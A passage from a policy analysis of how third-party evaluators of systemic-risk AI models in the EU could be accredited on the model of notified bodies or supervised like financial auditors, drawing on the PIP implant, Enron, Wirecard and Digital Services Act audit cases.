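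The AI Office is most likely to question the 20%, so the provider attaches the evaluator's accounts and the payment terms. The provider also keeps the declarations of interest and the record of the replication trial. The Code sets no period for keeping these, but ten years is sensible, since that is the Code's minimum for descriptions of model evaluations.

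## Accrediting evaluators on the model of notified bodies

The provider could have written a much shorter explanation if an authority had already checked the evaluator. Much EU product law relies on such checks. A company that makes lifts or heart valves often needs a certificate from a notified body, an assessment organisation that a member state has examined and reported ("notified") to the Commission. The AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, and the think tank interface has proposed accrediting the evaluators of general-purpose models as well. Notified bodies have a mixed record in medical devices. One missed a fraud for years, and manufacturers now often wait more than a year for a certificate.

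### How a body becomes notified

1. A member state sets up a notifying authority. The European Commission's *Article 28*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lets the state leave the assessment and monitoring of candidates to its national accreditation body, the public authority that checks laboratories and certifiers.
2. The candidate applies in its own country. According to the European Commission's *Article 29*, it describes the assessments it wants to do and the types of AI system it claims to understand, and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. A candidate without a certificate sends other documents that prove it meets the requirements.
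3. The authority or the accreditation body examines the candidate against Article 31. The people who then decide must not be the ones who did the examination.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it doesn't, as Blue Note Logic notes in its list of duties under the Act. If nobody objects, the body can start work.
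5. The authority goes on monitoring the body, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*, the Commission must also investigate when there is reason to doubt a body's competence.

Accreditation is therefore optional, though it shortens the wait.

### What Article 31 requires

The European Commission's *Article 31* lists the conditions for notified bodies. Most are stricter than the Code's conditions for external evaluators.

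| | Notified bodies (Article 31) | External evaluators (the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A legal person under a member state's law | An individual or an organisation, from any country |
| Independent of whom | The provider, its competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system | The provider, its subsidiaries and associates |
| Other business | No design, development or marketing of high-risk systems, and no conflicting consultancy | No specific rule |
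| Competence | Enough qualified staff permanently available | Expertise in the risk and in testing models |
| Confidentiality | Professional secrecy, except towards the notifying authorities | An agreement to protect commercially confidential information |
| Security | "Suitable cybersecurity requirements" | Appropriate internal and external protocols |
| Insurance | Liability insurance, unless the state is liable | None |

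Applying the notified bodies' rule on competitors to evaluators would very probably stop Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, from testing Mistral's models.

The rule on legal form would exclude researchers who work alone. It would also be a problem for METR, which is American, and for the UK AISI, because under the Act bodies from outside the EU are eligible only if the EU has an agreement with their country. The ban on other business might disqualify an evaluator such as Apollo, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

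Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 33 AI Act Subsidiaries of notified bodies and subcontracting*, a notified body may use a subcontractor if the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, the provider agrees, and the notified body takes full responsibility for the work. The body must also have enough expertise of its own to judge what the subcontractor delivers. Applied to model evaluators, these rules would exclude the "front" organisations that leave all the real work to someone else. Taken literally, they would also require an individual specialist, such as an aerosol scientist contracted to write twenty questions, to form a company and buy insurance first.

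### The standards behind a certificate

Accreditation bodies judge candidates against international standards, each of which covers a different activity. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a body that meets the designated standard is presumed to satisfy the law, to the extent that the standard covers the law's requirements. Jacobs, Kuch and their two colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body but wrote in their own names.

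| Standard | Who seeks accreditation | What the accredited body does |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, services and processes | Decides whether a product meets set requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examines an item and judges it, partly on professional experience |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measures something and reports the result |
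| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors of AI management systems | Certifies that an organisation manages its AI according to ISO/IEC 42001 |

The association of European accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's third-party procedure, which combines an audit of the provider's quality management with a review of its technical documents. That standard suits a body that decides whether a product passes or fails. Under the Code, an external evaluator only supplies a measurement, which the provider then uses in its own decision.

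ISO/IEC 17025 is therefore the closest fit. An accredited laboratory has to validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where it can, compare them with those of other laboratories. A provider tests the same skills when it asks a candidate to replicate a published score. Red-teaming has no fixed procedure and is closer to inspection, so a full scheme would probably also borrow from ISO/IEC 17020.

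ISO/IEC 42006 is the least useful standard here, even though it is about AI. A firm could satisfy it by auditing companies' policies and records without ever having tested a model.

### Systemic-risk models are outside the system

Notified bodies do not assess systemic-risk models today. The Act requires their certificates only for certain high-risk AI *systems*, meaning finished applications, and Jacobs and colleagues show that few systems need one. An AI component in a product needs outside assessment only if the product already does. Among the other high-risk uses, only biometric systems may need it, such as software that identifies people at a distance or infers their emotions. Providers of AI for hiring or education assess their own systems.

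The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIV* reproduces the codes that define what each notified body may assess. One code covers generative AI systems, "including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". A body with that code could assess an emotion-recognition product built on a leading model, but not the model itself.

The 2026 amendments make the AI Office responsible for the third-party assessment of some high-risk systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly. The provider pays the body directly, but the Commission chooses it. Since the rule excludes AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it will mostly affect biometric systems.

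### What a scheme for evaluators would need

The missing standard could be a model-evaluation supplement to ISO/IEC 17025. It would have to cover computing budgets, unseen test questions, reading transcripts and storing dangerous answers. The International Network's guide already covers some of this for automated tests, and AEF-1 addresses independence. No comparable guidance exists for attacks on safeguards or tests of agents.

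It makes more sense for one central authority to accredit evaluators than for national accreditation bodies to do it, and the obvious choice is the AI Office. The national bodies could do the job, as they do for laboratories, but each of the 27 would need staff who can tell a good biology test from a bad one, for a small pool of applicants.

However, the AI Office has its own conflict of interest. Article 28 bars notifying authorities from offering the same kind of assessments as the bodies they supervise. The AI Office runs its own evaluations and has hired METR and the group led by FAR.AI to help. It would be accrediting its own contractors and might find it awkward to reject one. A national accreditation body could examine the applicants and leave only the decision to the Office, which would at least separate the two roles.

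The legal change depends on how binding the scheme is meant to be:

- The AI Office could announce in guidance that it will accept accreditation as evidence of qualification. This needs no change to the Code, which Signatories must already read in accordance with the Office's guidance.
- A revised Appendix 3.5 could presume that an accredited evaluator is adequately qualified, or require accreditation. Either would bind Signatories only.
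- An amendment to the Act could extend the requirement to every provider of a systemic-risk model.

Existing law gives the European Commission little power to set rules for external evaluators. Under Article 92, it can set selection rules only for experts who evaluate models on its behalf. The 2026 amendments also removed its power to give a code of practice general validity across the Union, which might have made a rule in the Code apply to everyone.

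The scheme would also need a rule on whether finished evaluations remain valid when an evaluator loses its accreditation, since a provider may have relied on them to launch a model. It seems reasonable to let them stand unless the reason for the withdrawal, such as falsified records, casts doubt on them.

### Which gaps accreditation would close

Accreditation would be most useful for helping evaluators prove that they are competent and secure. An evaluator with five clients may now have to answer five different security questionnaires, which a single examination could replace. Accreditation would also make it harder for providers to abuse the exemption for those that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one.

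Accreditation would do less for independence. An authority can check that an evaluator has a conflict of interest policy and applies it, but the evaluator may depend on one provider and have no ties to another, so someone still has to check fees, shareholdings and former employees for each test.

Accreditation would not by itself change who chooses and pays the evaluator. Manufacturers usually choose and pay their notified bodies, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired this way. An accredited evaluator could still be lenient to please a client, and accreditation might make the leniency harder to notice because readers would trust the report more.

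### The PIP breast implants

Between 2001 and 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. The company had a valid European certificate throughout, because the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had audited and approved its quality system.

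PIP itself had appointed TÜV. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes a sophisticated fraud in which PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive false paperwork, and says that TÜV's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants. French criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

The civil courts considered whether TÜV should have noticed PIP's fraud. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But a body that had evidence that a device might not comply had to take all necessary steps.

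A French appeal court found such evidence in 2021. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court held that PIP had obviously bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. It ordered TÜV to pay EUR 3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, a total of at least EUR 39 million.

Accounts of the next stage differ. In its statement on the French supreme court's May 2023 decisions, TÜV stresses that the court quashed several appeal judgments in whole or in part and sent the case to Lyon. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that the court confirmed TÜV's liability for failures of control, prudence and vigilance. Both can be accurate, since a court can uphold the central finding and overturn other parts of a judgment. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 which held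 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made inspections that might have exposed the defect.

TÜV had notified-body status and trained auditors, but it showed too little curiosity about inconsistent figures, and an accreditation body would struggle to measure that quality in advance. An AI evaluator is better placed in one respect, because it tests the model itself rather than only checking paperwork. But it usually has to rely on the provider's assurance that the version it tested is the one that goes on sale. An accreditation standard could require evaluators to check this, for example by rerunning some questions after the launch.

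### Stricter rules and longer waits

In a recommendation issued after the scandal and reproduced by Lexaris, the Commission noted that notified bodies were interpreting the same rules differently and set benchmarks for audits, including unannounced ones. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years for each manufacturer it covers. It also tightened the requirements for notified bodies and required existing ones to reapply for designation.

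That reduced their number for several years. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' own association, counts only 18 bodies designated for medical devices in 2020, three years after the regulation was adopted, and 52 in 2025. For laboratory diagnostics, a more specialised field with its own regulation, the number rose from 4 to 19.

In the *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*, 48% of the bodies said they take 13 to 18 months on average to issue a new certificate, and another 22% said they take longer. The survey attributes 58% of the time to manufacturers and 42% to the notified bodies. According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications and notified bodies had issued 18,010 certificates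 by the end of February 2026. The difference does not equal the backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates and some applications only change an existing one.

Stricter rules did not make notified bodies consistent either. In May 2026 the Commission adopted a further regulation on their procedures. Hogan Lovells' *EU moves to align Notified Bodies’ practices under the MDR and IVDR* explains that their certification practices had diverged significantly, which disadvantaged some manufacturers. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a consultancy's finding that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product range to cope with the new rules as a whole.

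AI providers would mainly wait for evaluators to become accredited, rather than for product certificates as device makers do, so the early shortage of notified bodies is the closer parallel. Suppose only four evaluators are accredited for biological risk in the scheme's first years, the same as the number of notified bodies for laboratory diagnostics in 2020. Ten providers with two models a year each would need 20 biological evaluations, or five from each evaluator. At 40 working days per evaluation, including preparation and the report, that is 200 days, nearly a full year's work for one team. Two launches in the same month would cause a queue.

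### The AI Act's notified bodies in 2026

The AI Act's own system is still incomplete. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. The Future of Life Institute reports that by 17 June 2026, nine had named both, twelve had made partial progress and six had named neither. Assessment bodies in those six countries therefore have nowhere to apply under the Act. The European Commission cited delays in designating authorities and assessment bodies as one reason for amending the Act.

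Lawmakers expect most AI assessors to come from existing product sectors. Germany, for example, intends to reuse its authorities for medical devices, machinery and radio equipment, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*. Bodies already notified under the relevant product laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendments let them submit a single application where the product law provides for one.

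Notified bodies have little spare capacity. In October 2025 Team-NB warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The association's survey found that notified bodies' in-house assessment staff then fell by 8% over the year. Notified bodies are unlikely to take on systemic-risk models as well, and few have staff who know how to elicit a model's capabilities.

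### The case for waiting

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) makes the most detailed argument that accreditation is premature. It compares three ways to raise the quality of firms that check AI systems: certifying individual professionals, certifying the firms' processes, and accrediting the firms themselves. The government chose to start with certifying professionals and concluded that the market was not yet mature enough for the other two.

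The roadmap's main concern about process certification is that best practice is still emerging, so a certificate "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Certification would also make it harder for a firm to change its methods. As a warning about time and expense, the roadmap cites security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer products, which takes six months to a year on average and which many firms avoid because of the price. It also finds that firms' services vary too much for general accreditation requirements and that few standards exist to accredit them against.

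Capability testing provides good evidence for this view. The UK AISI found that a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task was far too low for testing leading models' hacking ability. An accreditation standard written around that limit would have certified teams for using a method that gave wrong results. Accreditation usually lasts four or five years, with checks in between, and a provider that launches two models a year would release eight to ten in that time.

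But the roadmap covers a much broader market of over 524 companies, whose services range from bias audits to governance advice. Criteria for a few dozen specialists who test for four named risks would be easier to write. British policy has also changed slightly. UKAS, the national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, now leads the government consortium's work on professional certification, while the AI Security Institute and the National Physical Laboratory work on measurement.

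Certifying individuals would have two advantages that the roadmap does not discuss. The quality of a model evaluation depends heavily on a few people who change jobs often, and a personal certificate would move with them. It would also be open to researchers working alone, whom Article 31 excludes.

### interface's proposal and narrower schemes

In their paper for interface, Soder and Oueslati drew the opposite conclusion from the field's immaturity. They wanted the AI Office to accredit members of its Network of Evaluators for competence, independence and organisational integrity, and to supervise them actively. They also wanted the EU and its member states to support the market with grants and competitions.

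The Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms to undergo yearly outside audits even though platform auditing, like AI evaluation, was a new field. This precedent supports compulsory evaluation of AI models better than it supports accrediting evaluators, because the Act lets platforms hire auditors who meet certain conditions, and no authority has to approve the auditors first.

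A stronger reply to the roadmap is that someone has to judge evaluators now, whether or not the methods are settled. Under the Code, the provider does this, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Uncertainty about methods is a reason to judge cautiously, but it doesn't make the provider a better judge than a public authority.

An authority could also accredit competence without prescribing a method. Laboratories demonstrate competence through proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and an organiser compares the results. Evaluators could similarly all test the same older model and explain where their scores differ. The authority would then assess how they found and corrected mistakes, and could let them set the token limit themselves.

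Full accreditation for all four risks still looks premature, mainly because nobody has written the standard and few assessors could apply it. Smaller schemes could start sooner:

- *Security only.* Methods for checking security are much more settled than methods for testing models. An authority could accredit evaluators at three levels: ordinary access to an unreleased model, access to a version with few safeguards, and possession of the weights. Providers could then stop asking for an ISO certificate when an evaluator only needs a login.
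- *One risk.* Cyber offence is the best candidate, since a computer can often verify whether an attack worked. Biological risk may matter more, but results there depend more on expert judgement.
- *One kind of test.* An authority could accredit teams for automated tests, for which the International Network's guide exists, and leave red-teaming out for now.

Any of these should be voluntary at first. Accredited evaluators would be presumed qualified, while others could still prove their qualifications with documents, as candidates without an accreditation certificate can under Article 29. That would avoid a shortage like the one that followed the 2017 medical device regulation. The AI Office could begin with its planned scoring system. Scoring each evaluator once and letting several providers rely on the score would already be a simple form of accreditation.

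Security is the best place to start setting accreditation standards, because inconsistent security requirements exclude good evaluators most needlessly, and a mistaken standard there would do the least harm to the science of evaluation.

### The hypothetical evaluator as a candidate

The hypothetical evaluator meets the Code's conditions for this test, but it would fail an equivalent of Article 31. Its lead tester joins from a university for only 20 business days, and its only aerosol expert is a subcontractor, so it does not have enough qualified staff permanently available. It also has no liability insurance, and damages like those the French court awarded against TÜV in 2021 would be more than six times its yearly income of EUR 6 million.

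The rule on competitors is less of an obstacle. The evaluator earns EUR 0.6 million from other providers, but notified bodies earn their income from ordinary assessment fees. An authority would only have to confirm that none of the money pays for consultancy.

Under a security-only scheme, the evaluator could apply for the first two levels with its managed laptops, expiring user accounts and encrypted storage. It would not qualify to hold weights, so it would continue to do work that requires them on the provider's premises. The next provider considering it for a test through an interface could accept the accreditation and use the time saved to examine the evaluator's financial accounts and its two former employees.

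## Supervising evaluators on the model of financial auditors

An accreditation body learns most about an evaluator before the evaluator starts work, while supervisors of financial auditors put more of their effort into reviewing completed audits. They check whether the evidence in the audit file supports the auditor's opinion. This approach could suit a field that has not yet agreed on entry requirements, but its record in finance is mixed.

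### What supervision adds to a licence

Audit firms need a licence, much as notified bodies need a designation. Supervisors also inspect the firms, can sanction them, and hold them to professional standards and to independence rules that apply for as long as they audit a client.

Auditing standards require auditors to gather enough evidence for their opinion and record it in working papers, which inspectors may later read. If an auditor confirms a bank balance by telephone but keeps no note, inspectors treat the check as missing. Under such a system, an AI evaluator would have to keep its transcripts and record its computing budgets and why it ended elicitation when it did. A supervisor can impose sanctions, ranging from fines to a ban, on a partner as well as on the firm.

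Regulation 537/2014 and the Audit Directive contain the EU's main independence rules for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers.

| | EU rule for auditors | The same rule for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of firms | Ten years at most, which member states may extend to 20 after a public tender or 24 with joint auditors; then a four-year gap | At two models a year, 20 models before the first change |
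| Rotation of people | Lead partners step down after seven years and may return after three | One person could lead 14 evaluations in a row |
| Other services | Some banned, such as bookkeeping and designing financial controls; the rest capped at 70% of average audit fees over three years | No work on the safeguards under test, and a cap on other sales |
| Cooling-off | Lead partners wait two years before taking a senior post at the client | Lead evaluators wait before joining the provider |
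| Inspection | At least every three years for firms that audit the larger companies of this kind | Inspectors might be reading about models that nobody uses any more |

These periods are too long for AI, but the same kinds of rule could work with shorter ones. Under the cap on other services, an evaluator that earned EUR 1.2 million a year from testing a provider's models could still sell that provider another EUR 840,000 of permitted services. Banning services connected with the test would probably protect independence more than the cap does.

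### Enron and the PCAOB

American auditors largely regulated themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $27 million from advising the company and $25 million from auditing it, according to Brundage and colleagues, and could end up auditing work it had helped design.

In 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the US securities regulator. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and other firms with listed clients at least every three years. Listed companies and broker-dealers fund it through a compulsory fee, so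 its inspectors do not depend on the goodwill of the firms they inspect.

The Act still lets a company choose and pay its auditor, but it moved the decision from the executives to a committee of independent directors. An AI provider could copy this without any new law by having independent board members, rather than the team launching the model, appoint the evaluator.

### Whether inspections improve audits

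A natural experiment suggests that inspections improve audits. Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. In a 2016 article in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

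The study is good evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful, but weaker evidence that their opinions became more accurate, because frequent warnings can also come from excessive caution. Countries that shut out American inspectors may also differ in other ways.

The PCAOB found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% for the four largest firms. Such a deficiency does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong, and the rate for all audits is probably lower because the PCAOB deliberately picks many risky ones. Even so, after two decades of inspecting the largest firms, inspectors still found serious gaps in one in five of the audits they reviewed there. Brundage and colleagues add that inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about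 box-checking that could miss systemic problems.

### Wirecard

Germany had licensed auditors, an oversight body and the EU's independence rules when the payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. About EUR 1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in bank accounts in the Philippines probably never existed. Its auditor, EY, had approved the company's financial statements for roughly a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank to confirm the balances.

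The German oversight body fined EY EUR 500,000 in 2023, almost three years after Wirecard collapsed, and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. The body's head had by then lost the job after admitting to trading in Wirecard shares while the body was looking into the company's audits.

The Wirecard case shows that a supervisor that samples finished audits can miss a large fraud for years, and that supervisors need independence rules of their own. It does not show that supervision is useless, since nobody knows how many frauds it has deterred. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the weak record of audits against deliberate fraud that an AI auditing system has two honest options. It can state openly that it does not cover some kinds of deception, or it can commit the resources for unusually deep access and searching tests. Just as a financial auditor can confirm a balance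 with the bank, a model evaluator can get the record of which model version answered its questions directly from the provider's servers rather than from a summary by the provider's staff.

### The audits of large online platforms

The yearly audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) are the EU's closest precedent for outside scrutiny of technology companies. They cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies hire and pay their own auditors, who need no accreditation.

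Under the law, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It may not accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also needs proven expertise in risk management and technical competence. As Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, organisations that audit together may pool their expertise, but each must be independent. The same rule would be sensible for AI evaluators that use subcontractors.

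OpenAI will soon be subject to both systems. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and the additional duties apply from the end of December (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore need an auditor for ChatGPT's DSA compliance as well as evaluators for its models under the Code.

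Three accountancy firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). For the other two, X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a small specialist firm. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments* reports that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms. EY, for example, audits the accounts of both Meta and Google's parent company, and also audited Facebook and YouTube under the DSA. The ban on non-audit services does not clearly cover this, because a financial audit is itself an audit. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asked whether a firm in this position would hesitate to criticise the client.

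### What the platform audits found

Auditors grade each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the results look.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
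|---|---|---|
| Duties graded positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The bottom row mostly reflects the rule that a single failure decides the overall opinion, rather than severe auditing. The grades for individual duties are more informative, and they improved. Outsiders can't tell whether the platforms complied better or merely learned to document their compliance.

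*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that auditors had mostly avoided the difficult judgements. EY's report on Facebook gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating. For its audit criteria, EY copied the text of the law and sometimes added Meta's own definition of a term, such as 72 hours for "timely" handling of a user's complaint. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give any assurance about how the recommendation algorithms were designed or worked, although these are among the main sources of risk.

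The grades were also hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how auditors of eight platforms had checked compliance with the rules on labelling influencers' advertising. The auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with different rigour, but all found their platform compliant.

The audit firms had some good answers. Zornetta reports that before the first round, several had asked the Commission not to leave the criteria to auditors, because doing so would make results less comparable and could weaken auditors' independence. The law also requires "reasonable assurance", so an auditor has to confirm that the platform complies, which is harder than reporting that nothing seemed wrong. The firms defended their silence on matters under investigation by arguing that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Holznagel replies that the DSA contains no exception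 for such matters, and Albert suspects that the firms mainly feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

### X replaces its auditor

FTI Consulting did give opinions on matters under investigation. It was the only first-round auditor to find that a platform had failed to meet its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It reported, for instance, that X had not properly analysed how its recommendation system affected those risks.

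X declined to carry out the related recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. For the second round it hired BDO, which belongs to the same industry group as EY, KPMG and Deloitte. BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditor.

The public record does not show why X changed auditor, and FTI was not always strict. As Zornetta notes, FTI found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, while the Commission preliminarily found the opposite. But the DSA allowed X to replace a critical auditor with one that X could predict would say nothing about these duties, and Albert asks whether this amounts to "audit capture".

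Keeping the same auditor does not guarantee lenient results. Wikipedia apparently had the same auditor in both rounds, but it went from no negative grades in the first to the highest share of negative grades of any service in the second. The change may look larger than it was, because the auditor graded whole articles of the law at a time and KPMG counted each grade for every duty in the article.

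The DSA's independence conditions resemble the Code's but are stricter in one respect, because they include a fixed period without related services. Auditors still left hard questions open. Albert mentions that Britain's audit regulator had just fined BDO £6.5 million for fabricating audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. The DSA has no comparable supervisor, and no equivalent of the PCAOB, to check the evidence behind an audit and ask why questions were left open, though the Commission may reach a different finding about the platform.

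The DSA does better than the Code on publication. Anyone can read the audit reports, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) released a searchable library of them after the 2026 round, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Most of the criticism above was possible only because the reports are public. Under the Code, an evaluator's report may reach only the AI Office.

### An "auditor of auditors" for AI

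Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB's model. It would write standards subject to government approval, inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their credentials. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a ministry, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. A significant share of the board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

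They also propose a tiered accreditation programme. The lowest tier would certify basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). Organisations would qualify through certified staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still do technical work in a limited role, which would let academics join an audit without giving up their research.

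All this needs legislation, which Brundage and colleagues expect to take time. Meanwhile, they propose that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public reports on audit quality, published at least every quarter. One proposed measure is how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Such reports could start immediately, but the only penalty for a poor auditor would be a damaged reputation, and reports funded by AI companies would need safeguards against bias.

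### Independent verification organisations

American lawmakers have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues welcome the idea but warn that "momentum is outpacing design".

Under the proposal, a supervisor would inspect evaluation organisations by reviewing a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, evaluations with serious consequences, and evaluations that had drawn credible complaints. It would grade each one as accepted, accepted with specified corrections, or materially deficient. An organisation with an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An organisation with serious or repeated faults would not be allowed to take new work.

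Some of these suggestions go further than financial auditing. Evaluators would record their plan before testing and justify any later change. Supervisors would hide test cases with known answers in evaluators' routine work, so that evaluators could not make a special effort for them. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a company withheld information, evaluators could report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, which would remove much of the benefit of withholding it.

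Kalkar and colleagues also object that most of the American proposals focus on leading developers and catastrophic risks, and neglect the more common harms from businesses and public bodies using AI. The Code is equally narrow, but the criticism matters less there because the Code was designed to address systemic risks.

US laws and bills so far differ widely. California will designate qualified organisations but does not oblige developers to use them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, would require very large developers to be assessed by licensed organisations twice a year.

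### Illinois SB 315

Illinois has gone furthest. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in Charnock et al.), starting in 2028.

Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies, but that the law names no authority to approve them. Developers will therefore judge competence themselves, as providers do under the Code. "Financially independent" again raises the problem of ordinary fees. The developer has to "retain" the auditor, presumably for money, so a complete ban on fees would make little sense. The plural "companies" may still make the condition stricter than the Code's, since it could cover the 30% of income that the hypothetical evaluator gets from AI providers as a group, not just the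 20% it gets from one.

The audit required by SB 315 checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. This is much closer to accounting than model evaluation is. An Illinois auditor might check that a developer ran the biological tests it promised, while an evaluator under Appendix 3.5 runs such tests and reports how dangerous the model appears to be.

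### Checking a statement and measuring a hazard

Financial auditors check a company's statements against accounting rules developed over many decades. Two competent auditors with the same invoices should arrive at nearly the same profit. Evaluators of AI models have no equivalent rules for measuring how much a model helps someone grow a pathogen, so two good teams may disagree because they chose different questions or assumed different attackers.

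The difference is one of degree, because company accounts also contain estimates. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will default, and an inspector reviewing the audit asks whether the auditor tested the bank's assumptions and considered other evidence. Inspectors of AI evaluators could similarly ask why an evaluation team chose its computing budget, whether scores were still rising when it stopped testing, and who read the transcripts.

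A well-kept file can still contain a wrong result, for instance if the team followed a standard token limit that had become too low. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend lasting goals and practices that can change. A standard could require evaluators to show that more computing would not have raised the score much, but let them choose the number of tokens.

Inspectors of AI evaluators can also have a test repeated. This is harder in accounting, because an inspector cannot count in June the stock that a warehouse held on 31 December. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating tests, with equivalent access, as an inspection method. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, repeated tests could catch an evaluation that looked careful but got the wrong answer.

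Readers may also expect too much of a supervised evaluation. Many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Readers could similarly take an evaluator's finding of "no significant uplift" as proof that a model is safe. The evaluator's report should therefore state which attackers and methods the test did not cover.

### Cost and concentration

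Inspections need not be very expensive. Repeating a random fifth of a year's evaluations, 16 in all, would cost about EUR 5 million. Having three inspectors spend ten working days reviewing each evaluation's file would cost about EUR 0.5 million, assuming the same daily cost as an evaluator's staff. A supervisor could review all 16 files and repeat the three or four evaluations that raised the most doubt for roughly EUR 1.5 million. Writing standards and investigating complaints would add to this. The PCAOB had a budget of nearly $400 million in 2025, but it oversees the auditors of thousands of companies.

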